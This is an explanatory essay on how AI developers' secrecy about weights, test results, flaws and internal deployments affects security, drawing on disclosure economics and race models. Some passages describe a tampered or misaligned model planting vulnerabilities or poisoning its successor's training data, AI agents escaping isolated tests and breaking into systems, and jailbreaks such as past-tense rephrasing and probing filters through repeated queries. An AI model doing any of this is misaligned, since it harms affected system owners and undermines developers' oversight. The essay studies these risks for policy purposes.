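# Secrecy in AI development and its effect on security risks

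## What AI developers keep secret and how that could raise risk

Secrecy in AI development means that a company building AI systems deliberately withholds information about them from someone who could use it. The leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, publish part of what they know about their models but not other parts, such as how they trained a model, which tests it failed, or what it did when employees used it inside the company.

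Some of this secrecy clearly prevents harm. A company that published its server passwords, for example, would soon have its data stolen. The claim that other kinds of secrecy make security failures more likely or more severe is less obvious. It also combines several claims, because withholding information can do harm in different ways.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an information asymmetry in which developers know facts about a system's risk that outsiders, including those exposed to the risk, do not. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how a model did on internal tests, and they never share much of this outside the company. People usually propose transparency as the remedy, which means giving information to a named audience.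 That audience may be the public, a regulator, an auditor, a rival or an affected party, and the choice matters a great deal.

### What developers withhold, and from whom

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Some developers let anyone download their weights, while others guard theirs.

Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep training methods and data secret, namely to protect intellectual property, competitive advantage and the security of the model. They add that secrecy can also hide bad practices, such as training on unlicensed work. Auditors have a safety reason to ask about training data. Filtering it can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats, and outsiders can't check whether a developer has done this without knowing what the data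 contained.

Developers also hold test results and reports of flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. "AI flaw" is a wider term for any reportable defect in an AI system, including unsafe behaviour that no attacker provoked. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, also treats "flaw" as the broadest category, regardless of whether anyone meant harm or any harm has followed. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm or unauthorised access.

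Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it releases the model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that companies use these models to write code, generate training data and maintain the infrastructure on which later models depend. A model that someone had tampered with, or that pursued goals its developer never intended, could plant exploitable vulnerabilities in that code or poison the data for its successor. Outsiders see little of this internal use, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, could not establish whether companies test internal systems the way they test the ones they release.

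For each kind of information, some people could use it to reduce risk and others could use it to do harm or gain an edge:

| Information | Who could reduce risk with it | Who could do harm or gain an edge |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Researchers and auditors who inspect the model directly | Thieves, who then have the model |
| Training methods and data | Auditors, regulators, people whose data went in | Rivals |
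| Test results | Customers, regulators, other developers | Attackers looking for weak points; rivals gauging progress |
| Reported flaws | Users, and developers whose models share the flaw | Attackers, until a fix is in place |
| Internal deployment | Regulators, independent evaluators, the company's own board | Rivals; anyone trying to get round the monitoring |
| Incidents | The owner of the affected system, regulators, other developers | Attackers who copy the method |

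The words "open" and "closed" are too coarse to describe what AI developers keep secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to an AI system: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or programming interface, download, and fully open. These levels cover only access to the system itself, and information about the system may be shared with different people. For example, a developer can let anyone download a model without telling anyone what data it was trained on.

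Developers can hide a fact from rivals and still share it with government. Charnock and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. They propose building on this arrangement by giving the public a general account and giving regulators and trusted evaluators the sensitive detail.

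The best worked example is an assessment by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to remove information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material that might help other developers move faster.

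The evaluator saw the evidence, but rival developers did not. Anthropic's stated worry was about those developers, but the public could not see the evidence either, because anything published openly also reaches competitors. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know roughly where evidence is missing. Gaps this large are not inevitable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing further that was important to its conclusions.

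### Kerckhoffs's principle, and what counts as the key

Arguments about secrecy and security are much older than AI. In 1851 the locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs showed the public how to pick the best locks of the day, and told his critics that burglars already knew more about it than he could teach them. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy captures its whole design. Only the key, which is small and which users can change at will, has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later made the same point more bluntly when he advised designers to assume that the enemy knows the system.

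Security through obscurity relies on attackers' ignorance of a system's design to keep it safe. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) grants that hiding the design of a well-built system helps, because an attacker has to work out the design first. The paper objects to obscurity as the main protection because it creates false confidence, and the system's flaws exist whether or not anybody has written about them.

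*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences against inputs that fool a model, sets two conditions for what a defender may reasonably keep secret, like the key in cryptography. The secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker who can query the system should not be able to extract it. Fresh randomness on every run meets both conditions, but a single fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output they expected from the one they got.

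Carlini and colleagues propose that a secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by using the system. They did not have stolen models in mind, but their test sorts an AI developer's secrets quite well. Server passwords and encryption keys pass, because an administrator can change them quickly and no amount of conversation with the model should reveal them. Model weights fail on replacement. Bengio and colleagues report that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and spending that sum again would not disable a thief's copy. Read strictly, weights also fail on extraction, since every answer a model gives carries a little information about them.

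Developers can follow Kerckhoffs's principle and still keep their weights secret. The principle allows messages to stay secret, and weights are more like the message than the key. The key is the credentials that guard them. The design of safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for malicious code, is a harder case. If the filter works only while attackers don't know its rules, it depends on obscurity, and any attacker with an account can keep sending queries until the rules become clear.

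Charnock and colleagues have about the same view of what is safe to publish but are more protective of the rest. They see little danger in publishing how a company trains a model to behave well. Details of specific monitors and filters could expose vulnerabilities, so they would share those with trusted third parties instead of publishing them.

Kerckhoffs's principle may not transfer perfectly to AI. Hall and colleagues, who favour openness, concede that publishing the metric developers use to tune a system can make the system easier to game, and they know of no good analogue in computer security. They also report a suggestion that AI resembles biosecurity more than software security, because its vulnerabilities are similarly hard to fix. This second point seems more serious, because Kerckhoffs's advice is easiest to follow when the owner can repair an exposed weakness.

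### Full and coordinated disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw in another party's system has to decide whom to tell. Full disclosure means publishing the details to everyone at once, which lets users protect themselves immediately but also lets attackers start exploiting the flaw. Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor first and keeping the flaw secret from the public until it is fixed or a deadline passes, often 90 days. Without a deadline, the vendor could ignore the report indefinitely.

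*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed extending coordinated disclosure from software vulnerabilities to flaws in machine-learning models. One difficulty is that the vendor may not be the only party with a claim to be told first. Hall and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised its training data. The finder might tell the developer, the owner of the data, or the people the data describe, whose interests may conflict.

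### Five routes from secrecy to harm

Secrecy raises risk most directly when it keeps a warning from people who would have acted on it. A company that doesn't know an AI agent (a model that operates computers on its own) has entered its network won't know to change its passwords or search its logs. The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of 2026, which METR investigated, is one of the cases that made this a practical question. A private warning is enough to remove this risk if the recipient can do something about the problem.

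A developer may also repeat a failure that another developer has already had. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, a set of recommendations on adversarial testing, notes that AI failures may carry over between models and systems (2025). Bengio and colleagues add that a few models underlie applications in many sectors, and that even separately built models may share vulnerabilities. Yet according to Longpre and colleagues, companies and agencies that receive a report of an AI flaw do not pass it on by default, so a person who finds a flaw common to many models has to report it to each developer separately. Some reports go unshared because forms require different information and there is no agreed list of who should receive them, rather than because anyone decided to withhold them.

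Withholding information can reduce the number of people who look for flaws. Security researchers call the idea behind this concern "many eyes", after the programmers' saying that bugs become easy to find when enough people look. When the US standards agency NIST chooses a new cipher, it requires candidates to publish their designs in full so that everyone can attack them. A well-known limitation, which Hall and colleagues credit to the security writer Bruce Schneier, is that openness helps only if people study the code and the developers fix what they find.

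Secrecy could also make a company less likely to fix flaws it already knows about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts released systems, which companies often improve once a problem becomes visible, with internal ones, which no one outside the company is watching. A developer that keeps a flaw quiet may also have little economic reason to fix it, because many of the harms fall on third parties. But Charnock and colleagues cite a counter-argument from METR's earlier work, that a company required to publish whatever it finds has a reason not to look too hard. A disclosure rule could then leave everyone, including the company, knowing less.

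Finally, secrecy can lead rivals and governments to act on false beliefs. A government that underestimates a developer's internal systems may regulate too late. A developer that overestimates a competitor may cut short its own testing to keep up. Of the ways secrecy can raise risk, this is the one where disclosure can most easily backfire, because accurate information can also start a race. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal research, its competitors might speed up in response.

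Closing one of these routes may do nothing to close the others. For example, a private phone call to the owner of a breached system may be all that owner needs, but it doesn't help another laboratory that is about to run the same poorly isolated test.

### Withheld, unknown, or stuck inside the company

When the public learns late about a failure, the easy inference is that the developer hid it. That is one possibility of three.

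In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and gave the evaluator METR a private version, which included a doubt that the public one left out. In the public version, as quoted by the commentator Brinsa in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." In the private version, it put its central estimate just under two and judged that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had less reason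 to suspect that.

A developer may also fail to disclose a weakness because it doesn't know about it. Bengio and colleagues mention that researchers got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. Until somebody tried this, even a developer that published all its test results would not have revealed the weakness.

The remaining possibility is that some employees knew and the people who make decisions did not. In a hypothetical but plausible case, an engineer notices that a model under test has reached the open internet, reports this in a ticket, and goes on leave. Two weeks later, an executive who never saw the ticket approves the next round of tests on the same set-up. Nobody has deliberately withheld anything, but the company knew only in the sense that an employee did, and that knowledge did not inform the decision.

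A duty to disclose addresses flaws that a company knows about and withholds. It does little about a flaw recorded only in an engineer's ticket, which calls for a better reporting line inside the company. Flaws that nobody has found call for more testing. But if secrecy keeps outside researchers away, some of those flaws remain unfound because of what the company withheld earlier.

### What the evidence can establish

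Researchers can use mathematical models to work out when disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, or slows a race more than it speeds it up, but not to check whether the models' assumptions hold in the real world. With field data from software security, they can measure how fast vendors fix flaws and how fast attackers exploit them after publication. These measurements bear directly on the pressure to fix flaws and on whether warned users protect themselves, though software patching may be a poor guide to repairing an AI model.

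Audits of what AI companies publish measure how much the companies leave out, not how much harm the omissions cause. A blank entry in an audit can mean either that the company withheld a test result or that it never ran the test. The most useful evidence on the "many eyes" argument comes from giving outside investigators different degrees of access and comparing what they find.

Researchers can use incidents to establish who knew what and when, and so whether an earlier warning could have helped the affected party or another developer. But incidents are a biased sample, because only those that became public can be studied. The reasons companies give for withholding information, including trade-secret law, are evidence of their motives but only indirect evidence of the effects of secrecy. Researchers can also use incidents to test reporting laws, by checking whether a law would have required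 the company to tell anyone, given what it knew at the time, and whether the recipient could have acted on the information.

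## Formal models: when disclosure helps defenders, attackers or rivals

### How many times can an attacker try?

Programmers say "there is no security through obscurity", but a slogan of the Second World War was "loose lips sink ships". Peter Swire, an American law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, built a model to work out when each slogan is true.

In this model a disclosure can help attackers, by pointing them to a weakness they would otherwise have missed. It can also help defenders, by showing them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. Each effect may be large or small, which makes four cases. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of the article Swire published in 2004, gives their names:

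| Case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Small | Large | The design of a cipher that experts then try to break |
| Military | Large | Small | The position of a minefield |
| Information sharing | Large | Large | A warning about a new way to attack a common program |
| Public domain | Small | Small | Facts that anyone can look up |

Many AI flaws fall under information sharing, which is the hard case because disclosure helps both attackers and defenders. Attackers could immediately use a working method for getting past a chatbot's safety training, but so could every developer whose model has the same weakness. The obvious compromise is to send the method only to defenders, which requires knowing who they are and how to reach them.

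In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), an early draft of the model, Swire had already explained why secrecy protects a fort better than it protects a program. His standard example is a pit covered with leaves, with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The pit works well against the first intruder, but badly against the next one if the first survived or his friends saw him fall. So secrecy loses value as attackers make more attempts, learn more from each attempt, and share more of what they learn. Swire treats these three factors together as the extent to which each attack is still a first attack.

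Secrecy protects popular software poorly because attackers can experiment on many copies. Suppose there are twelve ways to break into a program and the designer has trapped eleven of them, so that a wrong guess permanently disables the copy. An attacker with one copy will probably disable it, but an attacker with twelve will lose at most eleven before finding the open route and posting it for everyone else.

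A chatbot with millions of users is in much the same position. Anyone with an account can try hundreds of phrasings in an afternoon for very little money, see immediately whether the model complied, and publish any that worked.

*Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), a mailing-list exchange between Aitel and Swire, partly answers this. Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. A hosted model runs on someone else's system, and its developer can limit attempts and close accounts. How much that helps depends on whether the developer notices that a hundred accounts belong to one attacker.

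Monitoring and central repair also make the case for secrecy stronger for hosted models than for the packaged software Swire considered. Swire would keep surveillance secret even where he would publish the rest of the design, because an intruder who falls into a pit learns where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing. A developer's methods for spotting suspicious accounts are hidden in the same way, at least until a ban gives a hint about them. Central repair matters because a vendor of packaged software has to tell millions of users about a fix, and can't do that without attackers hearing too. A developer that hosts its own model can fix it in one place without telling its users. This advantage disappears for a model whose weights anyone can download, because each person running a copy has to apply the fix.

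AI may also change the attackers. Worms and botnets repeat one attack everywhere, so their attempts against a given target typically all fail or all succeed. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models attackers clever enough to make every attempt different, or to learn from earlier successes and failures. It finds that small increases in the number or quality of defences can make up for exponential growth on the attacking side. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If an attempt gets past each independent layer of defence one time in ten, it gets past three layers one time in a thousand, and one extra layer cancels out a tenfold increase in attackers. But the arithmetic fails for any layer that depends on a secret, because once one attacker learns the secret and shares it, that layer stops hardly anyone.

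The main weakness of Swire's model is its lack of precise measurements. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), an admiring review on a security blog, called it "semi-mathematical" because Swire ranks the factors only as high or low. One factor is L, the amount an attacker learns from each attack. For a chatbot, L could be large or small depending on a detail as minor as whether a refusal mentions the rule that triggered it. Two developers who accept the model could therefore adopt opposite policies because they guess L differently.

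The model also depends on what attackers already know. Swire compared the open-source position to the strong form of the efficient-market hypothesis, in which prices reflect all existing information, public or not. If attackers are that well informed, they learn nothing new from disclosure. Shostack + Friends disputed the comparison, arguing that information about flaws circulates in public, restricted and underground markets, and can be plentiful in one but scarce in another.

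Swire himself didn't think knowledge spread instantly. The security experts he interviewed told him it often travelled surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers followed a script they didn't understand and gave up if a step failed. Keeping a flaw quiet while the vendor writes a fix therefore has some value. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found in field data that attackers do move faster after full disclosure. Attackers who can now ask an AI model why a step failed presumably leave the vendor less time.

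Sharing can also deter attackers. According to eWeek's *How Sharing Thwarts Hacks*, Schechter and the Harvard computer scientist Michael Smith argued that attackers who exploit flaws in common software will tend to avoid companies known to share attack data. A shared report makes the flaw less useful against other targets. If each break-in has a 1 in 20 chance of leading to such a report, the attacker can expect about 20 victims before the flaw becomes known, compared with about two if the chance is 1 in 2.

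### Why opening a system might change nothing

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, asked how much faster attackers and defenders each find flaws when they can see inside a system. His first answer, published in 2002, annoyed many people in the open-source movement. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* restates his proof that the two are equivalent under ideal conditions, but most of the paper covers how reality departs from those conditions.

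The proof uses reliability growth theory, the statistics of how software improves with testing. Suppose a program contains many bugs, and a random test triggers a given bug with a small probability r. After t tests the bug is still undiscovered with probability exp(−rt). Testers find the common bugs early, so the survivors are mostly rare ones. Under the standard assumptions, the number of bugs with a rate near r is proportional to k/r, where k depends on how good the code was to begin with. The chance that the next test hits a surviving bug is then the sum, over all values of r, of

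r × (k/r) × exp(−rt).

The r cancels against the 1/r, and the sum comes to k/t. Doubling the amount of testing halves the failure rate. (Anderson's main text leaves out the first r. His appendix has it.)

If hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find, attackers slow down by a factor of λ. But if testers have also been working without the source code, their effective testing time is only t/λ, which makes the system λ times less reliable. The two factors cancel, and attackers succeed at the rate k/t, as before. Anderson quotes an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems, though the result is the same for any λ.

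This equivalence holds only if secrecy hinders attackers and testers equally. But an AI developer's own staff can examine everything, while attackers and most outside researchers see only what the model does. Anderson considers the same arrangement at software companies and argues that the insiders' advantage soon stops mattering, because outside testers far outnumber them.

His formula shows how heavily outsiders must outnumber insiders for openness to add little risk. If insiders do an amount a of testing with full access and outsiders do an amount b with limited access, attackers with limited access succeed at the rate k/(λa + b). If the developer opens the system to everybody, the rate becomes k/(a + b), so secrecy is always at least slightly safer for the same testing effort. Suppose there are 50 insiders and 50,000 outsiders, and full access makes testing 100 times as effective (λ =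 100). The denominators are then 55,000 with secrecy and 50,050 with openness, so openness raises the attackers' success rate by about 10%. With only 500 outsiders, the denominators are 5,500 and 550, and openness makes attackers ten times as successful.

Openness is the better choice only if the extra outside testing it attracts exceeds (λ − 1) times the testing insiders do, or four times as much when λ = 5. The "many eyes" argument usually lacks such a threshold. A developer with a large internal testing team and few interested outsiders could reasonably stay closed on these grounds, provided its insiders actually do the testing.

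Timing also matters, because k/t describes only a system that has settled down. If everyone has tested a closed system for five years, with λ = 5, and the owner then publishes the code, attackers become five times as effective overnight, while defenders gain only as they do new testing. At the old level of effort, the failure rate takes another four years to return to its level just before publication. If publication brings in ten times as many testers, it takes about five months. A thief who steals the code and keeps it private gets the same advantage, while the defenders' outside testers get nothing.

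Anderson's proof assumes that there are enough bugs to do statistics, that they are independent, that people find them at random, and that vendors fix them immediately. The last assumption matters because finding a flaw that nobody fixes helps only the attacker. It is probably the worst fit for AI, and it was a poor fit for ordinary software too. Anderson cites a study showing that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time users reported them. He also recalls giving a vendor a grace period before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.

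Flaws are not always discovered independently, because finding one can help people find others. Banks protected cash-machine PINs with special processors whose design was fairly obscure, and for most of 20 years few people outside the payment industry looked at them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. The earlier lack of published attacks had shown only that few people were looking. AI models may have the same problem, because one trick that gets past a model's safety training often suggests many related ones.

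Testing also varies in quality, which the number of users measures badly. Windows and GNU/Linux both had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, even though Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users when Anderson wrote. By the formula, it should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. Anderson thinks hostile testers do much better than evaluators paid by the vendor. When Sky TV began encrypting the channel that carried *Star Trek*, students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption.

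Attackers also have an advantage when a system has many bugs that are each hard to find. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each taking a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, and can expect to find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, so the chance of having fixed the one the attacker uses is about 1 in 1,000. Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, concluded that disclosing and fixing flaws in such cases could do more harm than good, because patching hardly makes a system safer, while disclosure makes unpatched systems trivial to attack.

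If the supply of phrasings that defeat a chatbot's safeguards is practically endless, publishing them one at a time looks like Rescorla's case. It is more useful to publish what many of them have in common, because a defender might then be able to block every phrasing that shares it.

### When silence should give a firm away

Developers weigh their own interests as well as security when deciding what to disclose. *Swire on Disclosure, Redux*, from Shostack + Friends, reports that Swire's later work treats whether disclosure helps or hurts security as largely independent of whether it helps or hurts the organisation that discloses. A company may withhold information that would make everyone safer simply because a competitor would profit from it.

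Economists have a reason to think secrecy matters less than it seems. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that market pressure can force a seller to reveal even bad news, provided the seller can prove what it reveals and can't credibly lie.

Suppose the safety of firms' models is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and customers pay a price equal to the safety they expect. If every firm stayed silent, customers would pay 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 would do better by proving its safety. Customers would then know that the silent firms average 0.25, so firms between 0.25 and 0.5 would prove theirs too. This would continue until only the very worst firm had nothing to gain from disclosure, and customers could safely assume the worst of any firm that stayed silent.

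A cost of disclosure stops this process early. Let c be that cost, and let x be the quality of a firm that is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Silent firms have qualities between 0 and x, so customers pay each of them the average, x/2. The firm at x would get x − c by disclosing, and setting this equal to x/2 gives x = 2c. Firms below 2c therefore stay silent. If c = 0.2, that is the bottom 40% of firms. Customers pay each of them 0.2 and can't tell the mediocre firms from the dangerous ones. If c exceeds 0.5, no firm discloses.

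For an AI developer, c consists mostly of what rivals and attackers could do with the information, so it depends on who sees it. If a developer could show its results to a trusted evaluator who published only a verdict, c might fall to 0.05, and only the bottom 10% would stay silent. But customers would have to trust the verdict as much as the results themselves.

The process also stops early when customers can't tell whether a firm has anything to disclose, which the economist Ronald Dye modelled in 1985. Suppose disclosure is free, but only a fraction p of firms has run the safety test. Firms that haven't run it must stay silent, and a firm with a bad result can hide among them. The firm at the threshold x is indifferent when x equals the average quality of all silent firms. Those are the untested ones, a share 1 − p averaging 0.5, and the tested ones below x, a share px averaging x/2.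 The solution is

x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

If three-quarters of firms have run the test, the worst third of those that ran it stay silent. Even if 99% have run it, the worst 9% of those firms stay silent. If a rule made developers list the tests they had run, without the results, a silent firm could no longer pass as one that hadn't run the test, and firms would again be under pressure to reveal their results.

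Requiring firms to publish every test result, but not requiring them to test, could discourage testing. Under that rule, customers know that a silent firm is untested and pay it 0.5. A firm that tests also gets 0.5 on average, so testing costs money and brings in no extra revenue. When disclosure is voluntary and p is three-quarters, a tested firm gets 0.56 on average and an untested one gets 0.33, which gives firms a reasonable incentive to test. The model formalizes METR's worry that a company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason not to look. It leaves out that firms also test to find problems they can fix.

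All of this depends on customers noticing that a result is missing, drawing the right conclusion and paying less, which is hard for someone choosing a chatbot. The people most exposed to a security failure, such as the owner of a system that an AI agent breaks into, may also not be customers, in which case a developer loses no sales by keeping them ignorant.

### What rivals do with the information

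Rivals respond to information by changing how much care they take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

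In the simplest case, no team knows even its own capability. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But with n teams, it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). For two teams with complete enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, the safety level is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%.

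When teams know their own capability but not their rivals', weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful. A disaster is then likely only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead. With complete enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and disaster follows 70% of the time. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

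| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, where there is less enmity and a narrow range of capability, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues therefore overstate their result in the abstract, where they say that danger increases the more teams know about each other. They acknowledge the exception in the body of the paper. It is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but no AI developer is going to stop measuring its own models, so the last two columns are the ones to compare.

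The weakest assumption is that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces it with a model in which luck also affects who wins. A parameter m, the "decisiveness" of the race, sets how much a given lead raises the chance of winning. A net lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 10, and near certainty when m is 100.

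Whether public or private information is more dangerous can depend on m, which measures how much a small lead counts. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. If small leads count for little, a leader who can see a rival close behind has little reason to cut corners. Secrecy then does more harm than good, because weak teams that don't know how far behind they are keep taking risks.

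Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War arms races. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing itself far behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 the Americans had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had 4. An honest and believable disclosure might have prevented that race. After the Sputnik launch, public information instead sped up the race, because the Americans learned that they were narrowly behind. The researchers chose one case for each combination of public or private information and large or small gap, so the cases illustrate the model but hardly test it.

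In their model, states don't choose what to reveal, and everyone knows m, which measures how decisive the race is. Nobody knows m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a field and high near the end, when people understand how effort turns into results. If a developer's models are speeding up its own research, a small lead could grow quickly, which would also suggest a high m. On that view, Anthropic had a defensible reason to remove evidence about its research speed from METR's published assessment. But this is only a reason to keep the evidence from rivals, not from regulators, because neither race model includes a regulator.

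Emery-Xu and colleagues also extend their model so that the losing side can cause disasters too. This seems closer to AI, where every developer runs risky tests along the way. Safety falls further in this version because each side gets less of the benefit of its own care.

A wide gap between rivals can also be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of states deploying risky technology, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this line of work as finding that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Telling a bitter rival that it is far behind may therefore not make it more cautious.

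### Sharing capability and sharing safety

Race models mostly concern what teams know about each other's capability. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguishes this knowledge from other things a developer might share, using informal arguments rather than equations. Publishing code and scientific results brings competitors closer together. The leader then can't adopt a safety measure that makes its AI slower, or pause, even if the safety work needs another six months after everything else is finished. Bostrom considers openness about capabilities mixed, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race. He considers openness about safety techniques plainly good, unless it reveals too much about the rest of the work.

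He also gives an argument for letting outsiders work on safety in particular. Developers get regular, objective feedback on how capable their AI is but much less on how safe it is, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders' views should therefore improve safety work more than capability work.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues support Bostrom's distinction, although the researchers didn't use them for this. In their model, a team loses one unit of performance for each unit of safety it adds. If somebody publishes a technique that halves this loss, the mathematical effect is the same as doubling the range of capability, so two bitter rivals move from the first row of the table to the second. The chance of disaster falls from 67% to 33% if capabilities are private, and from 67% to 42% if they are public. If somebody then publishes code that halves the capability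 gap between the teams, they move back to the first row, and the danger rises in every column.

Some techniques make a model both safer and more useful, such as a method that makes it follow instructions more reliably. The net effect depends on which change is bigger. Bostrom worries about this spillover.

A leader can also trade knowledge for a rival's restraint, but not if it keeps all its discoveries secret. In *The IAEA Solution*, rivals can sometimes reduce the risk through a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact must be self-enforcing, and when the rewards of leading are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

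### An invented example: eight weeks of silence

Some information reveals very little about capability but is still very useful to other developers. Suppose a company discovers that its set-up for testing AI agents, which should be cut off from the internet, isn't. Three other firms use the same set-up. In this invented case, each of the three has an assumed 2% chance per week of an agent getting out and breaking into somebody's system, and the company says nothing for eight weeks.

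Three firms over eight weeks make 24 firm-weeks. With a 2% chance of a breach in each, the expected number of breaches is 24 × 0.02 = 0.48. The chance of no breaches is 0.98²⁴, or about 62%, so the chance of at least one is about 38%.

These figures assume that breaches at the three firms are independent. If a breach at one always meant a breach at all three in the same week, the expected number of breaches would still be 0.48, but the chance of at least one would drop to 15% because the breaches would be concentrated in fewer weeks.

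If the company instead warns the others privately on the first day and they take a week to fix the fault, only three firm-weeks of exposure remain. The expected number of breaches falls to 0.06, and the chance of at least one breach falls to 6%. The company can give this warning without revealing what its model can do, so rivals have little reason to speed up.

A public warning would also reach attackers. If all three firms still need a week to fix the fault, publication does more harm than eight weeks of silence only if it makes a breach more than eight times as likely during that week. If the fix takes four weeks, doubling the weekly risk is enough to cancel the benefit. Publication should barely raise the risk when the danger is that an agent gets out of a badly isolated test on its own, because attackers' knowledge hardly matters in that case. If outsiders could use the fault to break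 in, a private warning is much better.

A private warning does have to reach every affected firm. If the company knows of only two of the three firms, the third stays exposed for all eight weeks. The expected number of breaches then rises from 0.06 to 0.20, and the chance of at least one breach is 18%.

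## Field data from software security

The hypothetical example of eight weeks' silence relied on guesses about how long a fix takes and how much publication helps attackers. Researchers have measured both for ordinary software, mostly with data from the 2000s. None of them could run the ideal experiment of publishing a random selection of flaws and keeping the rest secret. Somebody chose which flaws to publish, usually for reasons that may also affect how fast the vendor reacts or how many people attack.

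### Do vendors fix flaws faster under pressure?

Vendors seem to release patches faster once the public knows about a flaw. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC, a US centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors, with records from the security website SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. To illustrate the 137% increase, suppose a vendor has a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, so that half of such flaws are patched within 34 days. The increase raises the daily chance to 4.7%, and half are then patched within about two weeks.

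Vendors also patched faster when a flaw was severe or when CERT/CC had handled it. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and that vendors valued its analysis. If so, a private report from an organisation like CERT/CC creates some of the same pressure as publication.

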